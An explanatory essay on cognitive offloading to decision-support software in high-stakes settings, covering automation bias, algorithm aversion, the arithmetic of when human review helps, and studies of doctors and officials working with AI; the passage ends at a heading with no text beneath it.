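# Cognitive offloading to machines in high-stakes decisions

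## What cognitive offloading is and what can go wrong with it

Cognitive offloading is the use of a physical action or an outside aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands. For example, people write shopping lists so they don't have to remember what to buy, and use calculators so they don't have to do the arithmetic themselves. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as acting physically to change how much information a task requires a person to process, and later work commonly cites this definition. Its examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

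Even small acts of this kind save a good deal of effort. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) cites a calculation about the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players also pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, so the action replaced some of their thinking.

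People now offload parts of decisions to machines, including decisions in which a mistake can kill someone or deprive them of their freedom or livelihood. A doctor receives a software reading of a scan, a judge receives a score estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a military officer receives a list of possible targets. Such software is usually a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject the machine's recommendation.

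### Offloading a sum and offloading a judgement

A user can often check a calculation easily, for example by multiplying 23 by 17 to confirm that 391 divided by 17 is 23. Judgements are seldom this easy to check. Suppose software recommends that an official refuse a disability claim. The official can confirm the name and dates, but to know whether refusal is right, they must read the medical file and weigh the evidence. If a full check takes as much work as the original task, the reviewer either saves no effort or leaves part of the recommendation unchecked. There may also be no agreed answer to compare the recommendation with, since two careful officials can read the same file and disagree.

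The history of calculators is a limited guide to the effects of offloading to generative AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Generative AI extends offloading from storage to reasoning and composition, and the paper leaves open whether it will have similar benefits. One reason for doubt is that a student with a calculator still has to work out which calculation the problem requires, while a reviewer given a finished recommendation may have nothing left to work out.

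Some evidence suggests that people who hand over judgement find it hard to tell how well they are doing. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave participants diagnostic decisions with differing amounts of help for memory and for judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked unaided. Those who offloaded judgement became overconfident, while those who offloaded both memory and judgement became underconfident, so more help did not always mean more confidence.

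*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users over three waves of questions. Their confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%, while their accuracy on one test problem stayed between 46.7% and 50.0%. The paper interprets the fall in confidence as a sign that participants became less able to verify answers. They might equally have become more realistic, given how often they were wrong. This comparison is loose, though, because confidence in checking answers and accuracy in solving problems are different measures.

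### Who does the work, who decides and who answers

Discussions of machine advice often conflate three separate matters: who does the mental work, who formally decides, and who is responsible for the result. When a parole board member reads a software risk rating and signs a refusal, the software has done much of the mental work, but the member has made the decision. The signature alone does not settle whether the member, the board, the agency that bought the software or the company that built it should be held responsible for a wrong refusal. The same separation happens without machines, as when a manager signs a clerk's recommendation without reading it.

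In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must act before the machine's recommendation takes effect. This determines who formally decides, but not how much of the thinking that person does.

Clark and Chalmers deny that mental work always happens inside the head. They count a process in the world as part of a person's thinking if everyone would call it thinking were it done in the head. Their best-known case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address there, much as his counterpart Inga recalls it from memory, and on their account he believed the address before he opened the notebook. They call three features crucial: Otto consults the notebook constantly, can get at the information without difficulty, and automatically endorses what he finds. They consider it arguable whether he must also have consciously endorsed the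 entry at some earlier time. They remark briefly that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person, but they do not work out who is to blame when an aid misleads its user into harming somebody else.

Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine a recruiter, Janet, who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool that influenced Janet, attention turns to its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from Janet's own thinking, and Janet seems responsible for them. The system counts as part of Janet's mind partly because Janet endorses its output automatically. On this view, the less Janet questions the system, the more firmly its faults count as Janet's, although an employer would want a reviewer to question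 it.

Heersmink (2017), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, accepts that a person and a tool can act as one system but holds that only the human in control can bear responsibility, because a tool does not care about being punished. This view rules out blaming the software but does not settle how to divide the blame between Janet, the employer and the developer. Some philosophers also argue that certain harms leave a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be blamed.

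### How a reviewer can go wrong

An invented example helps define the remaining terms. A heart clinic receives 100 referral letters. Software flags those it classifies as urgent, and a nurse must approve or change each classification. The software misclassifies ten letters, flagging four patients who could safely wait and missing six who needed urgent care.

If the nurse gives one of the four an urgent appointment because of the flag, that is a commission error, or acting on a wrong recommendation. If the nurse overlooks a patient who faints during exercise because no flag appeared, that is an omission error, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. Complacency means checking too little, as when the nurse opens fewer letters than a failure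 rate of one in ten calls for. The two can occur separately. A complacent nurse never reads about the fainting, but a nurse who does read about it may still defer to the software because of automation bias. Researchers long studied the two separately, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed a single explanation based on attention. In that review, complacency arose when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention.

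Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, giving a machine's output less weight than its reliability justifies. After one embarrassing flag, the nurse might start to ignore the software and rely on first impressions, even if these are right less often. This leads to false overturns, in which a person replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compares research on automation bias, which finds that people are overconfident in AI, with research on algorithm aversion, which finds that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

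Calibrated reliance means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the clinic, the nurse would keep the 90 correct classifications and change the ten wrong ones. How often the nurse agrees with the software does not show whether reliance is calibrated. A nurse who changes the ten wrong classifications agrees with the software 90% of the time and ends with no errors. A nurse who instead changes ten correct ones also agrees 90% of the time, but ends with 20 errors.

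A more typical nurse might find seven of the ten mistakes, which is a catch rate of 70%, and wrongly change five of the 90 correct classifications. That leaves eight errors in place of ten. With seven false overturns the review would have gained nothing, and with nine it would have done harm. In general, if the machine's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's catch rate is *c* and the reviewer overturns a fraction *f* of the correct recommendations, review reduces the number of errors only when

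*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the software is wrong one time in ten, a nurse who catches 70% of its errors can overturn up to about 7.8% of its correct classifications before the review adds more errors than it removes. If the software is wrong one time in a hundred, the limit is about 0.7%. This count treats all errors as equal, but a clinic may gladly accept several wasted appointments to find one patient in danger.

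### The false security of a human in the loop

Institutions often respond to worries about machine decisions by requiring a person to approve the decisions. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that this creates "a false sense of security". Kahn writes about armed forces, but the point also applies to hospitals and courts. Requiring human approval does not by itself reduce the risk of using a machine, and it may make an accident more likely by adding to the load on someone who is already under stress.

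Kahn treats military AI as a continuation of a long line of devices that moved work from the operator to the equipment. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb. In Vietnam, operators marked the target with a laser and the bomb steered towards it. The JDAM guidance kits of the late 1990s needed only coordinates. With the automatic target recognition now in development, operators define a set of targets and an area for the system to search. Kahn concludes that the main danger lies in how people use such systems, above all in automation bias.

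The bombsight, the laser and the guidance kit all helped to hit a point that a person had chosen, and a miss was judged against that point. Target recognition continues this development, but reviewing it is different because it takes over part of the judgement about what the object is. An operator who doubts the result has to look at the imagery and decide again.

Kahn's other main example is the catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than even an elite pilot can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch, but the pilot remains responsible for it. This is good evidence that responsibility does not require manual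 control, and that human intervention can make things worse. It is a weaker model for judging targets or patients, because a catapult launch is a narrow task that crews repeat many times, and everyone on deck knows within seconds whether it succeeded.

Other work supports the warning about false security. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examined driver-assistance accidents at Tesla, aviation incidents at Boeing and Airbus, and air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy. They concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot air-defence missile, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017).

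Sources disagree about the remedy. Kahn mainly emphasises training, testing, doctrine and organisational rules, which armed forces can impose on their users more easily than most employers can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design faults, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The design argument has force, because training can teach operators to be suspicious of a recommendation but cannot tell them the reasons behind it if the system does not display them. Kahn also asks for better design, so the two differ only in emphasis, but that difference affects whether an inquiry after an accident looks first at the operator's conduct or at the contract for the system.

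### Why high stakes matter

Forgetting an item because it wasn't on a shopping list is easy to fix, but many of the decisions that people now share with machines can't be reversed. Breaking Defense reported that two of the 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 Iraq war destroyed friendly planes, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The second was destroyed after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, and a single wrong classification could kill an aircrew before anyone had time to correct it.

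Those errors at least came to light at once. In the invented clinic, an unflagged patient may fall ill months later in another hospital, and the nurse may never hear of it. A person whose claim an official wrongly refuses may not appeal. The problem is harder in courts, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble therefore looks the same in the records as a correct detention, while everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant whom software rated as low risk and that person commits a crime.

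Late or missing feedback also makes reviews less effective. Reviewers learn when to trust a machine partly by finding out when it was wrong, so they can't learn from errors that nobody discovers. Those errors may even count as successes in the statistics, which makes the machine appear more reliable than it is and gives later reviewers a reason to check less.

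## Choosing which parts of a decision to give to a machine

Institutions rarely hand a whole decision to a machine. A hospital may let software monitor patients and leave treatment to the doctors, or let it calculate a dose that a nurse then injects. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. Because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, the researchers wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effect on human performance, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

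### What each stage changes for the person

When a hospital ward uses sensors to gather the information for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nurses no longer go round measuring pulse and temperature. The ward gets more readings, including at night. But a nurse taking a pulse by hand would also notice if the patient was confused or had stopped eating, and the sensors record neither. The chart looks complete, so nothing prompts the doctor to ask what is missing.

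If software also analyses the readings, the doctor sees a risk score instead of several dozen numbers. The doctor still has to think about the patient to decide on treatment, but the score affects which patients get attention, since a doctor short of time starts with those at highest risk and may never reach those at lowest risk.

Letting software select the action changes the doctor's job the most. Once it recommends an antibiotic, the doctor only has to check the recommendation for problems instead of working out what the patient needs, and can do so without considering a different diagnosis. The degree of automation also matters. The doctor has more to do when the software lists several options than when it recommends one, and least to do when it orders the drug unless the doctor objects within ten minutes.

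When a pump then gives the drug, nobody reads the label at the bedside, so one of the last chances to notice a mistake is lost. But automating only this stage can leave the judgement with people. In the carrier launches described earlier, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, but the crew decides whether to launch.

The stages also depend on one another. A doctor who approves the antibiotic because the risk score is high has checked the machine's recommendation only against its own analysis. If a loose sensor produced the score, this check will not catch the error. A reviewer at a late stage therefore needs some evidence that did not come through the earlier stages, and the same is true in military targeting.

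### The work that automation leaves behind

Designers who regard operators as unreliable tend to automate as much as they can. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that this leaves operators with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate. In the industrial plants and cockpits Bainbridge discussed, this often meant taking over when something had gone wrong. Operators therefore had less practice than before when they met the hardest cases, even though handling a fault takes more skill than normal running.

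They also lacked an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over at short notice has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Suppose a hypothetical doctor reads 100 scans, 90 easy and ten hard, and misreads 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a total of 2.9 errors. If software takes over the easy scans, the doctor's overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 20%, even though the doctor is no worse at reading scans. If lack of practice then raises the error rate on hard scans to 25%, the doctor would make 2.5 errors on those ten. Total errors would fall only if the software made fewer than 0.4 errors on the easy scans, where the doctor used to make 0.9.

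Bainbridge found a further difficulty in monitoring. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. Where people must check the details, Bainbridge wanted computers to decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method is more efficient. The most successful systems might also need the most money spent on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

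A reviewer who is wrong more often than the machine can still improve on it if the two make mistakes on different cases and the reviewer can tell which cases those are. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for many decisions. The early experiments that Bainbridge cited had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that automation helps most when the workload is high.

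### Whether the two together beat the better one alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They used Hedges' *g* to compare results across different tasks. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

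People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as writing, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 effect sizes this could be chance. Approving a claim or classifying a scan is a choice between fixed options, so −0.27 is the relevant figure for most high-stakes reviews.

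Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research team had used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and adding them lowered the AI's accuracy. They were good at identifying birds, and on that task the combination beat both. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

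The search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so these results mostly describe older kinds of AI, and they varied widely between experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with a loss when participants got no such feedback (*g* = −0.31) and with a possible gain when they did (*g* = 0.30, with an interval that included zero). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain this. Even if feedback is the cause, the finding is of little help to courts and benefits offices, where officials often never learn the right answer.

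Since then, researchers have run many trials of doctors working with large language models. In the best-known early trial, by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. In a second trial, the same group asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that doctors with the model scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

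Later trials found larger gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs. Doctors scored 75% unaided, 82% when they answered first and then saw the model's view, and 85% when they saw it from the start. The paper reports the model's score alone as 87% in the results section and 90% in the abstract. The model's score was not statistically different from the assisted doctors' scores, but it came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real gap.

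In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors on multiple-choice questions. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA, with citations, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

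| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases, model's view first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

So AI help has become more useful to doctors, but mostly because the models now do better than doctors on this kind of test. Doctors with AI help still tend to score between their unaided result and the machine's. The same thing happens outside medicine. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments on matching photographs of faces, and people with AI help did not beat the AI's accuracy in any of them.

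A stronger model has not closed the gap between doctors using AI and AI working alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since extended with newer models), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American doctors real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems on their own, partly because the doctors left out useful suggestions from the model. Adding those suggestions would have produced better answers than either the doctors or the model gave. But this calculation was made with hindsight and assumes that doctors could have told the useful suggestions from the rest.

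Combining human and AI judgments may work better than asking one to review the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from either group alone, because the two made different mistakes. This suggests that doctors know things the models don't, and that much of this knowledge is lost when a doctor has to decide whether to accept a finished answer.

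Results on real patients are more modest. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI help and 2.0% of the others, and the trial found no significant effect after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716. The trial had no group treated on the AI's advice alone, so it can't show whether clinicians with AI help did better or worse than the AI would have done alone.

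### How many false overturns a review can afford

Adding a human reviewer to a machine does harm if the reviewer wrongly overrules it too often. Suppose a machine is wrong in 4% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns 3% of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 400 errors and the reviewer corrects 200 of them. But the reviewer also turns 288 of the 9,600 correct answers into wrong ones. That leaves 488 errors, or 4.88% of cases, compared with 4% for the machine alone.

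Review breaks even when it adds as many errors as it removes. By the formula given earlier, that happens when the rate of false overturns is

*f* = *ec* / (1 − *e*) = (0.04 × 0.5) / 0.96 ≈ 2.1%.

The reviewer in the example is less than one percentage point over the limit. At 3% false overturns, the same reviewer would have to catch 72% of the machine's errors to correct as many answers as they spoiled. A reviewer who caught every error would still make the results worse by overturning more than about 4.2% of the correct answers.

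The counts from Chanda and colleagues allow the same calculation for real doctors. CORA was wrong 92 times, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those cases, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right 644 times, and the doctors finished with a wrong answer in 67 of those cases, a false overturn rate of 10.4%. At that catch rate, the false overturn rate would have to be below 4.8% for the doctors to do better than following CORA every time. The doctors made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA's help, while following CORA every time would have produced 92. In 61 of the 67 false overturns, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and stuck to it.

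All this assumes that every error is equally harmful. Suppose instead that missing a dangerous illness does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If all the machine's errors are missed illnesses and all the reviewer's false overturns are false alarms, the machine alone causes 400 × 10 = 4,000 units of harm per 10,000 cases. Review reduces this to 200 × 10 + 288 = 2,288 units, even though it raises the error rate. The break-even rate rises tenfold, to about 20.8%.

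The same reviewer does far more harm than good if the roles are reversed, so that the machine's errors are all false alarms and the reviewer's false overturns all dismiss real illnesses. The machine alone then causes 400 units of harm, while the reviewed system causes 200 + 2,880 = 3,080. The break-even rate falls to about 0.2%.

Most reviews produce some of each. The limit is then 2.1% multiplied by the average harm of the errors the reviewer corrects and divided by the average harm of the errors the reviewer creates. If half the corrected errors are missed illnesses, their average harm is 5.5. If a tenth of the false overturns dismiss a real illness, their average harm is 1.9, and the limit is about 6%. An institution can change this limit by changing what the reviewer is allowed to do. For example, a nurse who may raise a patient's priority but not lower it can cause false alarms and delay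 other patients, but can't wrongly lower an urgent patient's priority.

Another option is to review fewer cases. Suppose the machine can pick out 1,000 uncertain cases that contain half of its 400 errors. The same reviewer, checking only these, would correct 100 errors and create 24, leaving 324. This assumes that the machine can identify its uncertain cases and that the reviewer performs as well on them as on the rest. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because the uncertain cases are likely to be the hard ones.

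### Whether to keep a person when accuracy falls

If a machine is more accurate than its users, they can do better by always following it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that this raises the question of why a person should take part at all, ethical and legal reasons aside. There are at least two practical reasons for a person to take part, and one moral one.

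Machines may fail in situations unlike those they learned from, where a person might see at once that something was wrong. Tests built from past cases can't show how often such failures happen. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called AI performance "jagged" because leading systems did well on some difficult tasks and failed at some simpler ones. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when doctors changed details of a case that shouldn't have affected the advice.

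But people do badly in unfamiliar situations too, especially if the machine has handled all the familiar ones. They also have to notice that a case is unusual, and the machine's answer may look as confident as usual. In the example above, review adds 88 errors per 10,000 cases. If ordinary errors are equally harmful, keeping a reviewer for emergencies is worthwhile only if, over the same number of cases, review also prevents rare failures that would do as much harm as 88 ordinary errors. Average accuracy can't show whether it does, so reviewers who have worked with the machine for some time need to be tested on unusual cases.

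People may also know facts that the machine doesn't. A doctor can see that a patient is frightened, or learn that nobody at home can help with injections. Most of the trials above gave doctors and models the same written case, so they probably understate what doctors contribute in a clinic. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites a study of outpatient care in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

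When a machine lacks relevant facts, the obvious remedy is to supply them. A hospital can add a question about help at home to its form. It can't do this for every fact that might matter, but it can for those that come up often. Extra information can also make decisions worse. A judge who meets a defendant learns things that are not in the file, but also sees the defendant's clothes and skin colour, which could bias the decision. A reviewer has a much stronger case for overriding the machine when they can name a fact it lacked than when they simply have a different impression.

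The moral argument for leaving some decisions to humans, however accurate the machine, is that the people affected may be owed a human judgement. A person facing prison or the loss of a child may have a claim to be heard by someone who can understand what the decision means and has to answer for it. Bainbridge made the related point that the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. Public acceptance is a practical constraint, however, and does not show that the public is right.

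But people also have a claim to a correct decision. Someone wrongly sent to prison gains little from knowing that a human made the mistake. The right balance plausibly depends on the decision. Few patients would accept a less accurate reading of a scan just to have a person do it, because all they want is the right answer. A criminal sentence also expresses a community's blame, and it is harder to see how a machine could do that.

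If a defendant is owed a human judgement, a judge's signature on the machine's recommendation is not enough. The judge has to choose the action, and the machine should at most gather and analyse the information. If the machine predicts the outcome better than the judge, a court that chooses this arrangement should expect to lose some accuracy and should find out how much.

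## How people decide whether to rely on the machine

An institution can choose which parts of a decision to automate, but each reviewer still has to choose how far to rely on the result. The main psychological explanation of this choice is metacognitive, meaning that it starts from people's judgements of their own thinking. A person estimates how well they would do alone and how well they would do with the aid, allows for the effort each would take, and picks the better option. If a right answer is worth *V*, the person uses the aid when

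*V* × *p*(aid) − *k*(aid) > *V* × *p*(alone) − *k*(alone),

where *p* is the chance of success the person expects and *k* is the cost in time and effort. Few people do this sum consciously, and a feeling of confidence or doubt usually stands in for it.

People decide based on how accurate they believe they and the machine will be, so a sensible choice can still turn out badly. Suppose a nurse expects to sort 80% of referral letters correctly alone and 90% with software, which also saves time. Using the software is the obvious choice. But if the software is right on only 70% of letters about children, and the nurse alone would still be right on 80% of them, the nurse will do worse on those letters by relying on it.

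The nurse could also use the software and check its answers. A nurse who believes the software is wrong in one letter out of 100, and expects to catch half of its errors, can expect to correct one error in 200 checks. At ten minutes a check, that takes about 33 hours. This may be well worth doing if the error is a missed heart condition, but the nurse may stop checking sooner than patients would want because the benefit goes to them. Higher stakes strengthen the case for checking, but not necessarily for relying on human judgement, because someone who thinks the machine is more accurate has more reason to follow it when a mistake would be serious.

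### Why people set too many reminders

Memory experiments test this account well because researchers can calculate the best choice and compare it with what people do. In *Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020), participants dragged 25 numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on a screen. Ten of the circles briefly appeared in a colour, which meant they had to go to a different side when their turn came. Participants could memorise this or immediately move each coloured circle next to the correct side as a reminder. Each coloured circle they remembered earned 10 points without reminders and between 1 and 9 points with them, depending on the round.

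In some rounds the computer dictated the method, which showed how accurate each person was with and without reminders. The number of points at which the two methods pay equally well is

10 × accuracy alone / accuracy with reminders.

Someone who remembers 55% of the circles alone and 100% with reminders should therefore use reminders whenever they pay more than 5.5 points.

Most people switch to reminders too early. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, ran a shorter version of the task with 164 people and trained half of them. The untrained half remembered 65.1% of the circles alone and 97.0% with reminders. On average, they should have switched to reminders when each circle remembered that way was worth 6.66 points, but they switched at 5.06. If circles remembered with reminders were worth six points, a typical participant would choose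 reminders and earn about 5.8 points per circle instead of the 6.5 they would earn from memory alone.

These participants had also predicted that they would remember only 47.2% of the circles on their own. If that had been true, the best switching point would have been about 4.9, close to the one they chose. On average, their choices were consistent with their beliefs, which were too pessimistic.

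The trained half made a prediction before each of five practice rounds and saw their score afterwards. Their bias was half that of the untrained participants, at 0.81 points. In a second experiment, with 416 people, training did not reduce the average bias, which was 0.79 points without training and 1.13 with the full training. Training did reduce the average distance from the best choice, which counts using too few reminders as well as too many, from 2.42 points to 1.99. Predictions helped only when participants also learned their scores. The smaller distance is fairly weak evidence for training, because Ngai and Gilbert had planned to judge it mainly by the average bias. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* reports an earlier experiment in which training improved people's predictions without changing their choices.

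Paying people for performance reduces the bias toward reminders, which suggests that it comes from a wish to avoid mental effort as well as from low confidence. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) models this effort as a loss of capacity, because holding one item in memory leaves less room for others, while a reminder takes only a small movement. People may also prefer reminders because the result is nearly certain. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, found that people made better choices when the rules described using reminders as losing points instead of earning fewer. This fits the general finding that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

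Each person's bias stays fairly stable over time, but it disappeared when Gilbert and colleagues told participants which method would earn more. A hospital can rarely give such advice for an individual patient. The reminders were also almost perfectly reliable, so participants mainly had to judge their own memory. Someone using a decision-support system also has to judge how often the system is right and how much work it will save.

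### Misjudging the time AI saves

People seem to overestimate the time that AI saves on short tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 836 people 24 tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists and summarising an article. The participants worked either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A sample of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take.

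People predicted how long they would take working alone to within three seconds on average. But they expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task, compared with 17 seconds for help from a highly intelligent person. Working with AI took 58 seconds longer than they predicted and was no faster overall than working alone. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easier ones. On a logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it.

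GPT-4o took only three seconds to reply, so people spent nearly all their time writing the request and dealing with the answer. A faster model would therefore help little, but one that wrote more clearly might help more. The work still felt easier with AI, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time.

From this they propose a feedback loop. People use AI because they expect it to save time, the work feels easy, and the ease convinces them that they saved time, so they use AI more. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. They compared groups at a single point in time instead of following anyone through repeated use, and one of their results fits the loop poorly. If using AI strengthened the illusion of saving time, frequent users should have misjudged the time by more than other users, but they did not.

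The tasks all took less than five minutes, and AI may save far more time on longer ones. But Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in which early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers by 19%, although the programmers had expected to work faster. If managers also overestimate how much time AI saves, they may leave reviewers no time to check its recommendations. For example, a benefits office that expects software to halve the time per claim may double each official's caseload.

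### Matching trust to the machine

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. An official may distrust the software and still follow it because overriding it means writing a justification. People may also examine a machine's reasoning less closely when they already agree with its conclusion, so an official who suspects fraud may be less likely to notice a bad argument for it.

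In an influential account of trust in automation, Lee and See (2004) called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it is likely to fail, and people who trust it too little reject useful help. Knowing the machine's average accuracy is not enough to decide when to rely on it, because accuracy varies between kinds of case.

Suppose software assesses 100 disability claims. It is right on 95% of the 80 claims with typed medical records and 60% of the 20 with handwritten ones, or 88% overall. An official working alone is right 80% of the time on both kinds. The official would make 20 errors by deciding every claim alone, 12 by always following the software, and 8 by following it only on the claims with typed records. But an official who knows only the 88% figure has no reason to treat the two kinds differently.

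*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) for the finding that people can rely too much on algorithmic advice relative to human judgement, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) for the finding that people rely too little on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. These findings are compatible, since people may start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply when it fails.

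A sharp drop in trust after one error can be reasonable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that a new system is excellent, with 1% errors, and a 10% chance that it is mediocre, with 20% errors. If its first recommendation is wrong, the chance that it is mediocre rises to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69%.

It would take about 14 correct recommendations in a row to bring this back down to 10%.

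Losing trust in a system after an error becomes algorithm aversion when the official gives up on a system that is still better than the alternative. If the official is wrong on 25% of claims, even the mediocre system makes fewer errors. The official cannot tell from the error alone whether the machine is worse than a person, and people's own mistakes are often harder to see. Aversion can last because someone who stops looking at the recommendations never sees the correct ones that would restore their trust.

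### An assistant that is secretly wrong half the time

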